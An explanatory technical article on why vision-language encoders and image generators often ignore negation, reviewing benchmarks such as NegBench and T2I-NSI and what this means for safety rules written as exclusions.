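# Negation failures in vision-language models and image generators, and what they mean for safety rules

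## How image systems read text, and where a "no" can enter

Models that connect text with images often treat "no X" much like "X", which researchers call affirmation bias. Early in 2025, people who asked ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant could get one with an elephant. Language Log's *Another elephant in the room* (2025), a post on a linguistics blog, shared an example from Reddit, and a reader of the blog gave the prompt as "Generate a photo of an empty room with absolutely NO elephants." Another reader tried the same prompt in Microsoft's Copilot and got a room with a tiny elephant in the middle. When the reader complained, Copilot's written reply described a new image without any elephants, but the image it produced had a bigger one.

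Asking for no elephant sometimes works, according to the user who opened *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also granted that clever prompters can keep the elephant out, but complained that the systems do not reliably deliver what people ask for.

Reliably keeping something out of an image matters more when that thing is harmful. Companies that run image generators write many of their safety rules as exclusions, such as "no nudity" or "no weapons". An exclusion rule here means any safety or content rule that states what an image must not show. Whether such a rule works depends a good deal on which component of the system receives it.

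When ChatGPT produced the elephant image, its language model wrote a prompt for DALL·E 3, a separate image generator that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes DALL·E 3 as a system that takes a text prompt and returns an image. According to *No elephants*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing from the weeks when this design changed, the image generator received the word "elephant" several times and drew an elephant. Copilot's reply fits this account, since its text showed no confusion about what the user wanted but the picture was still wrong.

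### How an encoder represents a caption

An image generator works on numbers, so a text encoder first has to turn the prompt into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Many encoders follow the design of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced at OpenAI. A CLIP-style encoder is a pair of neural networks. One takes an image and the other takes a text, and both produce a vector of the same length, the embedding of that image or text. Because the two kinds of embedding share one space, a program can measure how well a caption fits a picture by comparing their directions. The measure is cosine similarity:

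$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, and dividing by it makes the score depend only on direction. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Training then raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each step sets the real pairs against more than a billion wrong ones. For the first image in a batch, with embedding v₁, and captions with embeddings t₁ to t_N, the quantity that training tries to make small is the following, which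 *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) sets out in a slightly different notation:

$$\ell_1=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(v_1,t_1)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_1,t_k)/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores, and CLIP learns it along with its other parameters. A second term of the same form compares each caption with all the images, and the full loss averages the two terms.

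As an invented example, suppose a batch holds three captions. The right one has similarity 0.30 with the image, the wrong ones have 0.20 and 0.10, and τ is 0.07, its starting value in CLIP. The fraction is then about 0.77 and the loss about 0.26. To lower the loss further, training has to widen the gap between the right caption and the wrong ones. The formula scores each caption as a whole, with no separate score for individual words. Radford and colleagues chose this deliberately. They had first trained a model to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly, so they switched to the easier task of predicting which text as a whole belongs to which image. Training therefore shapes how the encoder represents a "no" only where the word helps to tell the right caption from the others in the batch.

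The encoder also has to compress each caption into a single point in the space. CLIP's text network processes the caption token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and uses its output at the end of the text to represent the whole caption. If the encoder handles negation properly, the point for "a desk without a lamp" lies closer to pictures of bare desks than to pictures of desks with lamps.

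### From text to picture

Most of the generators that people have tested for negation are diffusion models. To train one, engineers take an image, add random noise to it, and have a network predict the noise. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and runs the network many times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step, until a picture remains. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this much cheaper by running the steps on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. Their training objective is short:

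$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here ε is the noise added during training, z_t is the noisy compressed image at step t, c is the text embeddings, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The network receives c each time it estimates the noise, so the text can affect every step.

It enters through cross-attention, a type of layer that lets each region of the image draw on each token of the prompt. Generators use one vector per token here, where CLIP's comparison of captions and images uses one vector for the whole text. The layer computes

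$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries Q come from the noisy image, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the length of each query and key vector. The layer compares each region's query with every token's key to produce a score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the region receives a mixture of the tokens' values in those proportions. Researchers can display the weights as a map for each word. In the maps for "cat" and "bird" in *A-STAR* (2023), each word's weights are highest where that animal appears in the picture.

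Attention weights can't be negative, so cross-attention has no separate operation for removing a word's content. An image generator could still draw "a room without an elephant" correctly in two ways. The text encoder can mark the absence in the vectors it passes on, or the denoising network can learn from its training images how "without" affects the noun that follows. Both depend on training data in which negation made a visible difference.

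Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, takes its text embeddings from a CLIP text encoder, as *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) notes. Other diffusion models use a larger language model such as Google's T5, which was trained on more than image captions.

Another design has no separate generator. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E as ChatGPT's standard image generator with one that works inside GPT-4o, a multimodal language model (one that handles images as well as text). According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), DALL·E is a diffusion model, while the new generator is autoregressive, so it produces an image piece by piece, each piece conditioned on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces a sentence. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) still found negated things in many images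 from later OpenAI and Google models, although One Useful Thing had taken the new design to guarantee a room with no elephants.

### Forms of negation, and scope

English has several ways to say that something is absent, and an image system may cope with one better than another. Gautam and colleagues sort them into three forms:

- Syntactic negation uses a separate word such as "no", "not" or "without", as in "no streetlights".
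- Morphological negation builds the "no" into the word with a prefix or suffix, as in "unlit".
- Lexical negation swaps in a word with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" for "clean".

The lexical form is the easiest to turn into a picture, because "dirty" names something a camera can record. People often make the same conversion in their heads. In PBS's *Why A.I. Struggles with Negative Words*, the linguist Erica Brozovsky explains that one way to understand "the door is not closed" is to recode it as "the door is open". "The door is not red" is harder to recode, because the door could be any other colour. "No weapons" is also harder, because it has no single positive counterpart and endlessly many pictures would satisfy it.

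Negated adjectives are also imprecise. Brozovsky describes a study in which people rated phrases such as "not hot" on a scale of one to ten and took "not hot" to mean merely less hot. A rule that images should be "not violent" is vague in the same way. "No weapons" is clearer, though people may disagree about whether a kitchen knife counts.

A negation also has a scope, the part of the sentence that it applies to. In "a red cup with no spoon", the "no" applies only to the spoon, so the image must still show a red cup. An image can be wrong because it includes a spoon or because it loses the cup or its colour. For each prompt, Gautam and colleagues' test lists what should disappear and what should stay. The first part of following a negation is suppression, which means removing something that would have appeared without the exclusion. Leaving out the spoon doesn't count as suppression if the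 generator never draws spoons next to cups.

Moving the "no" changes what a sentence excludes. "No red cup with a spoon" rules out one combination but permits a red cup alone or a blue cup with a spoon. Safety rules often exclude combinations in the same way. OpenAI generally allowed GPT-4o's image generator to depict violence in artistic or fictional contexts, but aimed to block photorealistic, graphically violent images in certain contexts. To apply such a rule, a model has to work out which combination of content, style and context is excluded, which it can't do just by detecting blood or a gun.

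### Four places to write "no weapons"

Suppose a user wants a picture of a medieval blacksmith's workshop for a children's book, and the publisher allows no weapons. An image generator is likely to hang swords on the workshop wall, so the exclusion matters. Someone can write it in any of four places.

| Place | What a person might write there | Component that processes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "A medieval blacksmith's workshop with no weapons" | Text encoder and generator |
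| Negative-prompt field | "weapons, swords, axes, daggers" | Text encoder and generator, through a separate input |
| Instructions of a prompt rewriter | "Turn the request into a detailed image prompt. The image must contain no weapons." | Language model |
| Policy of an image checker | "Block the image if it shows a weapon." | Model that examines the finished image |

The first row shows a negated prompt, which is an ordinary prompt whose text says that something should be absent. The encoder and the generator alone have to connect "no" with "weapons" and with nothing else in the sentence.

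Gautam and colleagues distinguish negative prompts from negated ones. A negative prompt is a separate input, offered by many diffusion interfaces, that names in positive words what the generator should steer away from. The system applies the negation during sampling, usually through a method called classifier-free guidance, so the word "no" doesn't belong in this field. Taken literally, a user who types "no weapons" there is asking for weapons, though an encoder with a strong affirmation bias may represent the phrase as "weapons", and the generator would then steer away from them as the user intended.

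A prompt rewriter is a language model that turns the user's request into the prompt that the image generator receives. Its instructions can contain an ordinary "no", which a capable language model has a good chance of handling correctly. The rewriter can then leave weapons out of the prompt by describing something else, as in "A blacksmith's workshop with horseshoes and hinges on the walls". But if it writes "A blacksmith's workshop, no swords on the walls", the generator still has to handle the negation. Much the same thing happened with ChatGPT's elephant.

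An image checker is a model that decides whether a finished image breaks a rule. The operator can often avoid negation by asking the model a positive question, such as "Does this image show a weapon?", and having ordinary software block the image if the answer is yes. If the operator instead asks whether the image complies with the rule "no weapons", the checker has to interpret the negation itself. When Gautam and colleagues scored images automatically, they gave their scoring models only positive descriptions, such as "lit lamp" when the prompt had asked for an unlit one, because those models also have trouble with negation.

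A commercial service can use several of these places at once and can also apply a policy to the request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks requests before they reach the image generator. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies, then checks the text and images that go into the generator, and the finished image before the user sees it.

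## How CLIP-style encoders treat negated captions, and why

The text encoder is the first part of an image generator to process a negated prompt. Researchers can test a CLIP-style encoder on its own, because its similarity scores show which pictures it places near a caption such as "a beach with no people". Many use NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples built from photographs, videos and chest X-rays, which was presented in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025). The encoder has to either find an image for a negated caption or pick the right caption for an image, usually from four options.

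### What NegBench found

For the retrieval task, Alhamoud and colleagues took captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and added a statement that something was missing. One caption describes people making pies in a kitchen and adds that there's no fork. The researchers chose objects that often appear with others in the picture but were absent from it. The task is to find the right photo among 5,000, and recall@5 is the share of captions for which that photo is among the five highest-scoring. For OpenAI's CLIP, recall@5 fell from 54.8% with the original captions to 48.0% with the negated ones.

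That drop is modest, but an encoder can do well on this task without understanding negation. The negated caption still contains the original description, so "pies" and "pots and pans" may be enough to find the photo. The extra words are mostly a distraction, because "fork" makes the caption match pictures of forks more closely. Drops were larger on a synthetic set whose paired images differ by a single object. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had trained to handle word order and composition, lost 23.0 points there.

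Recall also counts some good answers as wrong, because COCO contains many similar scenes but only one photo is labelled as the match for each caption. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) instead asked a multimodal language model to judge CLIP's top-ranked photo. That photo was the labelled match for 24% of NegBench captions, but for about 40% it fitted the description and lacked the excluded object. For another 7% it fitted the description but showed the object. Most of CLIP's errors were therefore ordinary retrieval errors, in which the photo didn't fit the description, so retrieval scores are a weak measure of negation.

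The multiple-choice task isolates negation much better. The encoder scores four captions against an image, and the highest score counts as its answer. The captions follow three patterns, which a language model then rewords:

- affirmation, as in "This image includes A"
- negation, as in "This image does not include B"
- a hybrid of the two, as in "This image includes A but not B"

The wrong options say that a missing object is present, that a present object is missing, or both. For example, one picture shows a motorbike and no person. The correct caption states that there's no person. The wrong ones state that there's a person, that there's a person but no motorbike, and that there's no motorbike. If an encoder ignores "no", it treats the correct caption as "person" and the last wrong one as "motorbike", which fits the picture far better.

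CLIP made this error nearly every time. On VOC2007, an older photo collection with 20 types of object, it got 82% of the affirmative items right and 3% of the negated ones. Random guessing would get 25%, so something pushes CLIP towards the wrong answer. It often chose captions that denied the presence of a plainly visible object. Although these captions are negated, choosing them is affirmation bias, because the encoder treats "no motorbike" as a good description of a motorbike. Across all three patterns, the best score from any of the five CLIP models was 39%, by OpenAI's CLIP on COCO.

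Published scores on this test disagree. Alhamoud and colleagues report 39.2% for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO in their main text, but 16.3% in an appendix table. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, also report 39.2%, while Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, report 24.4%. NegBench has a template version and a reworded version of most questions, which may explain part of the spread. With this much variation, small differences between models mean little, but all of these scores are too low for practical use.

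Alhamoud and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a chat model that uses a CLIP image encoder but processes text with a language model. It did far better on the same kind of questions. CLIP's image encoder therefore captures enough detail to tell which objects are present, so the failure must come from how CLIP represents the caption or compares it with the image.

Two medical encoders also did worse with negated captions, even though clinical reports often state that a patient does not have a condition. Alhamoud and colleagues tested BioMedCLIP and CONCH on chest X-rays. In the control task, the encoder chose between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and a caption naming a different condition. In the negation task, the alternative was "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was 15.8 points lower on the negation task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH. Both encoders were trained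 on biomedical images and their captions, but CONCH specializes in pathology, so the X-rays also differed from its training images.

A simpler test gave a similar result. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a set of photos of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels. For each label, CLIP had to choose between an affirmative prompt and a negated one, such as someone wearing glasses and someone "not wearing" them. CLIP's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on faces with and without the feature, was 60.8%, where chance is 50%. The same model got 73.4% on ImageNet, where it chooses among 1,000 categories. Not all of the shortfall on CelebA comes from negation, though, because the labels include "attractive" and "pointy nose", which CLIP might misjudge even without a "not" in the prompt.

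### Larger and newer encoders

Making the encoder bigger hasn't reliably helped. Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions of CLIP whose image networks have 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and reported no improvement with size. The results in their appendix are mixed. The largest version scores 8 points higher than the smallest on COCO and 11 points higher on VOC2007, but 8 points lower on the synthetic images. Park and colleagues tested CLIP models on VALSE, a benchmark where the model must choose whether a picture fits "there are giraffes" or "there are no giraffes". Accuracy on VALSE fell from 71.0% for the smallest model they tested to 64.6% for the largest, while ImageNet accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.9%.

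Changes to the training method haven't solved the problem either. SigLIP replaces CLIP's loss with one computed separately for each image-caption pair, and Kang and colleagues found that it scored 26.3% on NegBench's COCO questions, about chance. CoCa and BLIP, which are also trained to write captions, scored 21.6% and 20.5%.

*Know-Thy-Not*, from October 2026, tests nine encoders from the CLIP, EVA-02, SigLIP and SigLIP2 families and finds much the same weakness. Kim and colleagues built a retrieval test, COCO-Confusion, in which every set of candidate images includes some that show the excluded object next to the wanted one. For the query "a car is present but no traffic light", the five images that SigLIP2 ranked highest all showed traffic lights. This is only one example, but the average scores also leave a lot of room for improvement. When Kim and colleagues added a separate penalty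 for images that contain the excluded object, the score for ranking the correct images first rose by as much as 25.6 points out of 100.

Newer encoders can still score higher on NegBench's retrieval task. *HANCLIP* (2026) reports a combined retrieval score of 427 for a large version of SmartCLIP, against 326 for a small standard CLIP. That gain could come from better matching of the affirmative part of the caption, without any improvement in handling negation. Sammani and colleagues wrote 900 short queries that depend less on the affirmative part, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The original CLIP's top result satisfied both the affirmative and negated parts of the query about 45% of the time.

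### Training data with few useful negations

CLIP learns language from captions, and captions rarely mention what a picture lacks. Park and colleagues counted negation words in LAION-400M, a public collection of 414 million image-caption pairs used to train many open versions of CLIP. Only 0.70% of the captions contained a negation, and negation words made up 0.08% of all words. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a different, unpublished collection, so the count is indirect evidence for that model.

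That 0.70% still comes to 2.9 million captions, but many of them can't teach an encoder what absence looks like, because the negation has nothing to do with the picture. One caption is for a rib recipe with which "you will NOT fail", and another is about how to change a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

Captions that describe a visible absence can also mislead an encoder, because people mention that something is missing mainly when others would expect to see it. The caption "no elephants today" probably belongs to a safari photo, and another visitor's safari caption might well mention elephants. Placing both captions near pictures of the savannah helps the encoder match them to their photos, but many of those pictures contain elephants.

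Alhamoud and colleagues raised CLIP's scores by training it further on captions with accurate negations, as we would expect if poor data is a cause of its failures with negation.

### Why matching rarely depends on "no"

CLIP can usually meet its training objective without making good use of the negations that do appear in its captions. To match "a cat on a sofa, no dog" with its photo, the encoder has to score that photo above the others in the batch. If the others show a racing car, a wedding and a bowl of soup, "cat" and "sofa" are enough to identify the right one. The "no" helps only if the batch also contains a photo of a cat on a sofa with a dog. Sammani and colleagues note that such close contrasts rarely appear together, even in very large batches. At the rate negations appear in LAION, a batch of 32,768 pairs would contain about 230 captions with any negation.

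Captions that consist only of a negation create a different problem. Kang and colleagues point out that "an image without a turtle" correctly describes nearly every image in the batch. But CLIP's loss counts only the image paired with the caption as a match, so training pushes the caption away from thousands of other images that it also describes correctly.

Kim and colleagues have tried to prove that the objective can't teach a real exclusion. They assume that every image vector is a sum of concepts, such as "cat" and "dog", whose directions are at right angles to each other. An image has a positive amount α of "dog" if it shows a dog and none otherwise. The caption's vector has its own dog component, β, which can be positive, zero or negative. Take two images that differ only in that the second one also contains a dog. For the caption "a cat without a dog", their scores differ by

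$$s(\text{cat})-s(\text{cat and dog})=-\alpha\,\beta$$

The picture without the dog scores higher only if β is negative. If β is zero, the dog doesn't affect the score and the two pictures tie. If β is positive, the encoder has an affirmation bias and the picture with the dog scores higher, as happened with SigLIP2 and the traffic lights.

The theorem concerns the part of training that pulls a caption towards its matching images. Images that correctly match "a cat without a dog" contain no dog, so their average has no dog component. The caption's own dog component, β, therefore adds nothing to the match whatever its value, and this part of training does not push β below zero. Because the caption's vector has a fixed length, a nonzero β would only shrink its other components, so the best value for β is zero.

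But CLIP's loss also pushes each caption away from the other images in the batch, and the theorem leaves this part out. The full effect on β follows from differentiating the half of the loss that compares one caption with all the images, setting aside the fixed length:

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \beta}=\frac{1}{\tau}\left(\alpha_1-\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\,\alpha_k\right)$$

Here α₁ is the amount of dog in the matching image, α_k is the amount in image k, and p_k is image k's share of the softmax, which is larger for images that currently score well. For "a cat without a dog", α₁ is zero. If any image in the batch shows a dog, the right-hand side is negative and training correctly lowers β. This effect is strongest when images with dogs wrongly score high.

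Kim and colleagues recognise that their theorem doesn't cover contrasting examples. They argue that training on them would produce a general "negation" shift in the vector instead of a rejection of the particular object. Whether or not they're right, the push is missing because few captions provide it, not because it's impossible in principle. In nearly all the other captions, "dog" means that there's a dog in the picture.

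### Where negated captions end up

The effects of this training are visible in the embeddings. Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated sentences for each of several objects and plotted their embeddings with principal component analysis, which projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most. In the plot for CLIP, the affirmative and negated sentences overlap. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a different plotting method in *Not Just What's There* and found a similar pattern. Sentence pairs about different things lay far apart, but "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lay close together.

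An invented two-dimensional example shows how this produces wrong rankings. The first coordinate stands for dogs and the second for cats. A photo of a dog has the vector (1, 0), a photo of a cat (0, 1), and a photo of both (0.71, 0.71). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

| Caption and its vector | Photo of a dog | Photo of a dog and a cat | Photo of a cat |
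|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" at (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| "no dog" with affirmation bias, at (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| "no dog" opposite to "a dog", at (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.71 | 0.00 |

An encoder can register a negation and still return the wrong pictures. In the middle row, the "no" turns the caption's vector 37 degrees away from "a dog", but both photos with dogs still rank above the cat photo, the only correct one. The vector would have to turn more than 67.5 degrees to put the cat first.

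### What happens to "no" inside the encoder

The real CLIP does encode negation. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 COCO captions, had a language model negate each one, and trained a linear classifier on the text encoder's internal vectors to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. At the encoder's fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for all three CLIP models they tested. This doesn't contradict the overlapping plots, since a small but consistent difference can disappear when a plot keeps only the directions with the most variation. However, the classifier only had to detect that a caption contained some negation, not identify what was negated. Its accuracy was also higher in the middle layers than in the late ones, which are closer to the embedding that CLIP compares with images.

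Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, followed the word through the layers with a method called causal tracing. They used 490 items from VALSE, each with an image, a true sentence and a false one that differ only in a "no". For a picture of giraffes, the sentences might be "There are some giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP gives the true sentence a score S_true and the false one a score S_false, and the gap between them is

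$$d=S_{\text{true}}-S_{\text{false}}$$

They then ran the sentence with "some" again, replacing the encoder's internal vector at one layer and one word position with the one from the sentence with "no". They repeated this for every layer and position. If a replacement lowers the score by d*, its causal tracing effect is d*/d. In a made-up example where d is 2, a replacement that lowers the score by 1.2 has an effect of 0.6, so the vector at that layer and position is enough to reproduce 60% of the difference that "no" makes.

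Up to layer 3 of 12, nearly all of the effect was at the position of "no". At layer 4, it dropped sharply there and moved to the last two positions in the sentence. It remained spread out in the middle layers, where no single position reproduced more than 60% of it. In the last few layers, it was concentrated at the final position, from which CLIP takes the embedding of the whole caption. When the negated sentence was the true one, the first word of the object's name also contributed, especially in the middle layers.

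Attention heads control how much each position draws on the others. Quantmeyer and colleagues also found that only 8% of the heads responded specifically to "no" to any notable degree. The strongest of these heads, in layer 4, carried information from "no" to the second-to-last position, matching the movement seen in the tracing results. It also responded strongly to "no" in 554 sentences from a separate dataset.

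The experiment shows how the effect of "no" moves through CLIP better than it explains CLIP's mistakes. The route comes from the 153 items that CLIP got clearly right, and the attention patterns were nearly the same when it was wrong. The method measures how much of an effect each position can restore, so it can show little when "no" fails to produce the right effect. Replacing one vector at a time also can't show how several positions work together, and sentences like "There are no giraffes" are much simpler than most prompts.

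Some of the errors may be failures of vision rather than language. CLIP got 68.6% of the items right overall, but 85% when the object was in the picture and took up at least a tenth of it. If the encoder barely detects a small giraffe in the distance, it can still get "no giraffes" wrong even if it handles the negation perfectly.

### One point for everything without a dog

Better training could presumably make the encoder use its negation signal, but a single vector may be a poor way to represent an absence. Pictures without dogs include kitchens, beaches, car parks and almost everything else. Suppose they fall into K unrelated kinds, whose vectors v₁ to v_K are all at right angles to each other. The vector that matches every kind equally well, and as closely as possible, is

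$$t=\frac{v_1+v_2+\dots+v_K}{\sqrt{K}}$$

and its similarity with each kind is 1/√K. With 100 kinds, that's 0.1. The caption "a kitchen" can score close to 1 with a picture of a kitchen, but "no dog" can't score above 0.1 with all 100 kinds at once, although it is just as true of the kitchen.

This matters most when a system compares different captions for the same image or accepts any match above a fixed score. Ranking images for a single caption is easier. In the last row of the table above, the vector opposite to "a dog" ranks the cat first even though the cat's score is 0. Most negated prompts also say what should be in the picture, so the vector can point toward that content. In the same two dimensions, "a cat without a dog" could be (−0.71, 0.71), which would rank the images correctly, scoring 0.71 with the cat, 0 with the pair and −0.71 with the dog.

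Kang and colleagues go further and claim to prove that no space of this kind can represent both basic image content and negation. They don't assume any particular training method. Instead they imagine perfect encoders that can place every image and text wherever is best, as long as all vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity measures the match. Their simplified world has M concepts, no more than the number of dimensions. The concepts don't overlap, and each has one typical image and one text. Writing i(x) for the image of x, t(x) for its text and t(¬x) for the text "not x", they require that

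$$t(x)\cdot t(\neg x)<t(y)\cdot t(\neg x)$$

$$i(x)\cdot t(\neg x)<i(x)\cdot t(y)$$

$$t(x)\cdot t(y)<t(\neg x)\cdot t(\neg y)$$

The first condition requires "not a chair" to be further from "a chair" than from other texts. The second requires a picture of a chair to be further from "not a chair" than from other texts. The third requires "not a chair" and "not a penguin" to be closer together than "a chair" and "a penguin", because many pictures fit both negated texts but no typical picture fits both affirmative ones.

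The proof starts with M concepts spread as evenly as possible, so that any two have a similarity of −1/(M − 1). The position for "not x" that is closest to all the other images and furthest from the image of x is then exactly opposite the image of x. Flipping every concept this way keeps the distances between them the same, so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are exactly as far apart as "a chair" and "a penguin", which breaks the last condition.

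Even if the proof is right, it doesn't explain why searches for "no dog" return pictures of dogs. In the space it describes, a picture of x has a similarity of −1 with "not x", so it correctly ranks last. Only the comparison between two texts gives wrong results.

The proof also needs more than the three conditions. They only ask for certain similarities to be larger than others, but the proof assumes that "not x" has to be in the best possible position by one particular measure. Without that assumption, all three conditions can hold together. Take 11 evenly spread concepts, so that any two have a similarity of −0.1, and give each text the same vector as its image. These vectors fill only 10 dimensions, and the assumptions allow at least 11. Let n be a vector of length 1 along the spare dimension, and set

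$$t(\neg x)=-0.6\,i(x)+0.8\,n$$

"Not a chair" now scores −0.6 with a picture of a chair and 0.06 with a picture of a penguin. "A penguin" scores −0.1 with the picture of the chair, which is higher than the −0.6 for "not a chair", as required. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" have a similarity of about 0.60, far above the −0.1 between "a chair" and "a penguin". The two negated texts share the component n, which marks a text as negated.

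Some text encoders come close to representing objects and negation along separate directions. When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the same sentences with a Sentence Transformer, a model trained only on text, one direction separated the objects and another separated affirmed from negated sentences. This shows that a single vector can hold both kinds of information, though not that CLIP could learn to do the same, because the Sentence Transformer never has to match its vectors with images.

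The results of Kang and colleagues' remedy also suggest that the single vector is only part of the problem. They kept CLIP's separate vectors for each word and image patch, and trained a small network to score the whole grid of similarities between them. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 95.7% on a test of matching objects with their colours, but only from 41.5% to 48.6% on NegBench's COCO questions. They attribute the smaller gain to the stock phrases in their training captions, which would again make data the limiting factor.

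Stable Diffusion uses one vector per token, so the limits of representing a whole caption as a single point don't apply to it directly, but its text encoder was still trained as part of CLIP.

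## What image generators draw when the prompt says "no"

To learn how image generators handle negation, researchers have to generate images from negated prompts and look at them. The encoder's trouble with negation isn't enough to predict the result, because a generator could learn to use the "no" that CLIP represents internally, and many newer generators don't rely on CLIP alone.

In 2024, Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman tested DALL·E 3 and another diffusion system with a few hundred prompts about relations, numbers and negation, and had people rate the images. According to Gautam and colleagues, the negation prompts failed most often, and no model got above 50% agreement from the raters. A test of that size can show that the problem exists, but not much about how it varies with the wording or with the thing to be left out. Gautam and colleagues' own benchmark, T2I-NSI, has more than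 a thousand times as many prompts.

### Paired prompts

T2I-NSI consists of pairs of prompts in which one asks for something and the other negates it. One pair is "A tiger is present in a dense jungle clearing" and "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing." A language model wrote 759,869 pairs from a catalogue of 5,082 objects. The researchers generated images for about 152,000 of these pairs with three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, so only the wording differed.

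Three scoring models rate each image from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the negated thing. One is CLIP, one answers questions about images, and one locates objects in them. R⁺ is the median of the three ratings for the image from the positive prompt, and R⁻ is the median for the image from the negated prompt. The difference is the Negation Sensitivity Index, or NSI:

$$\text{NSI}=R^{+}-R^{-}$$

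A generator would score close to 1 if it always drew a lamp on request and never drew one after "without", and about 0 if it responded to both prompts the same way. The invented ratings below are for "a desk with a lamp" and three possible results of "a desk without a lamp".

| Image | CLIP | Question answering | Object detector | Median | NSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt, lamp visible | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | – |
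| Negated prompt, lamp still visible | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Negated prompt, lamp gone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Negated prompt, lamp gone, detector wrong | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A generator's overall score is a weighted average over its pairs. It leaves out pairs whose positive image is rated below 0.3 and gives less weight to pairs where the scoring models disagree.

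Gautam and colleagues also label each pair, counting a rating of at least 0.7 as high and one of at most 0.3 as low. A pair is a success if the rating is high for the positive prompt and low for the negated one. If both are high, the negated thing is still present in the image. If the positive rating is high and the negated one falls between 0.3 and 0.7, the generator has partly suppressed it. In nearly all the remaining pairs, the positive image rates below 0.7, which is too low to judge whether the negation worked.

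| Model | Pairs | NSI | Success | Still present | Partly suppressed | Too weak to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 151,970 | 0.038 | 0.29% | 15.5% | 12.1% | 71.8% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 151,970 | 0.031 | 0.06% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 74.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 151,970 | 0.020 | 0.03% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 73.6% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 1,200 | 0.093 | 1.58% | 11.4% | 24.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 717 | 0.090 | 1.95% | 7.7% | 19.0% | 71.4% |
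| Midjourney v7 | 228 | 0.027 | 0.00% | 19.3% | 13.2% | 67.5% |

The last three models are proprietary, and their prompts came from a different language model, which might have made the prompts easier. Gautam and colleagues therefore ran the open models on the same 1,200 pairs. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and the open models averaged 0.027, a 3.5-fold gap. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored 3.3 times as high as the open models on its 717 pairs, while Midjourney v7 did no better than they did.

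The form of the negation also mattered. FLUX.2 scored 0.058 with opposites like "dirty", 0.029 with words like "unlit" and 0.027 with "no" or "not". The other two open models' scores fell in the same order, so "no" and "not", the form exclusion rules usually take, were also the hardest. All three models did worst on relations such as "not on the table", though the scoring models may also recognise relations less reliably than objects.

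### What the scores leave out

An NSI of 0.038 doesn't mean that FLUX.2 obeys 3.8% of negations. All the scores are low partly because of the scoring models. CLIP gives nearly the same rating whatever the picture shows, with most of its ratings between 0.58 and 0.63. The median of the three ratings can therefore reach 0.7 only if both other models rate the image that high, and it can fall to 0.3 only if both rate it that low.

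The object detector makes this unlikely, because its ratings differed on average by no more than 0.011 between the positive and the negated image, whereas the question-answering model's ratings differed by 0.09 to 0.16. In the last row of the lamp example, the lamp is gone, but one mistaken detector keeps the NSI at 0.20, so a success is counted as a partial suppression. Gautam and colleagues also set the 0.7 and 0.3 thresholds by hand, and the shares in the table change considerably with other thresholds.

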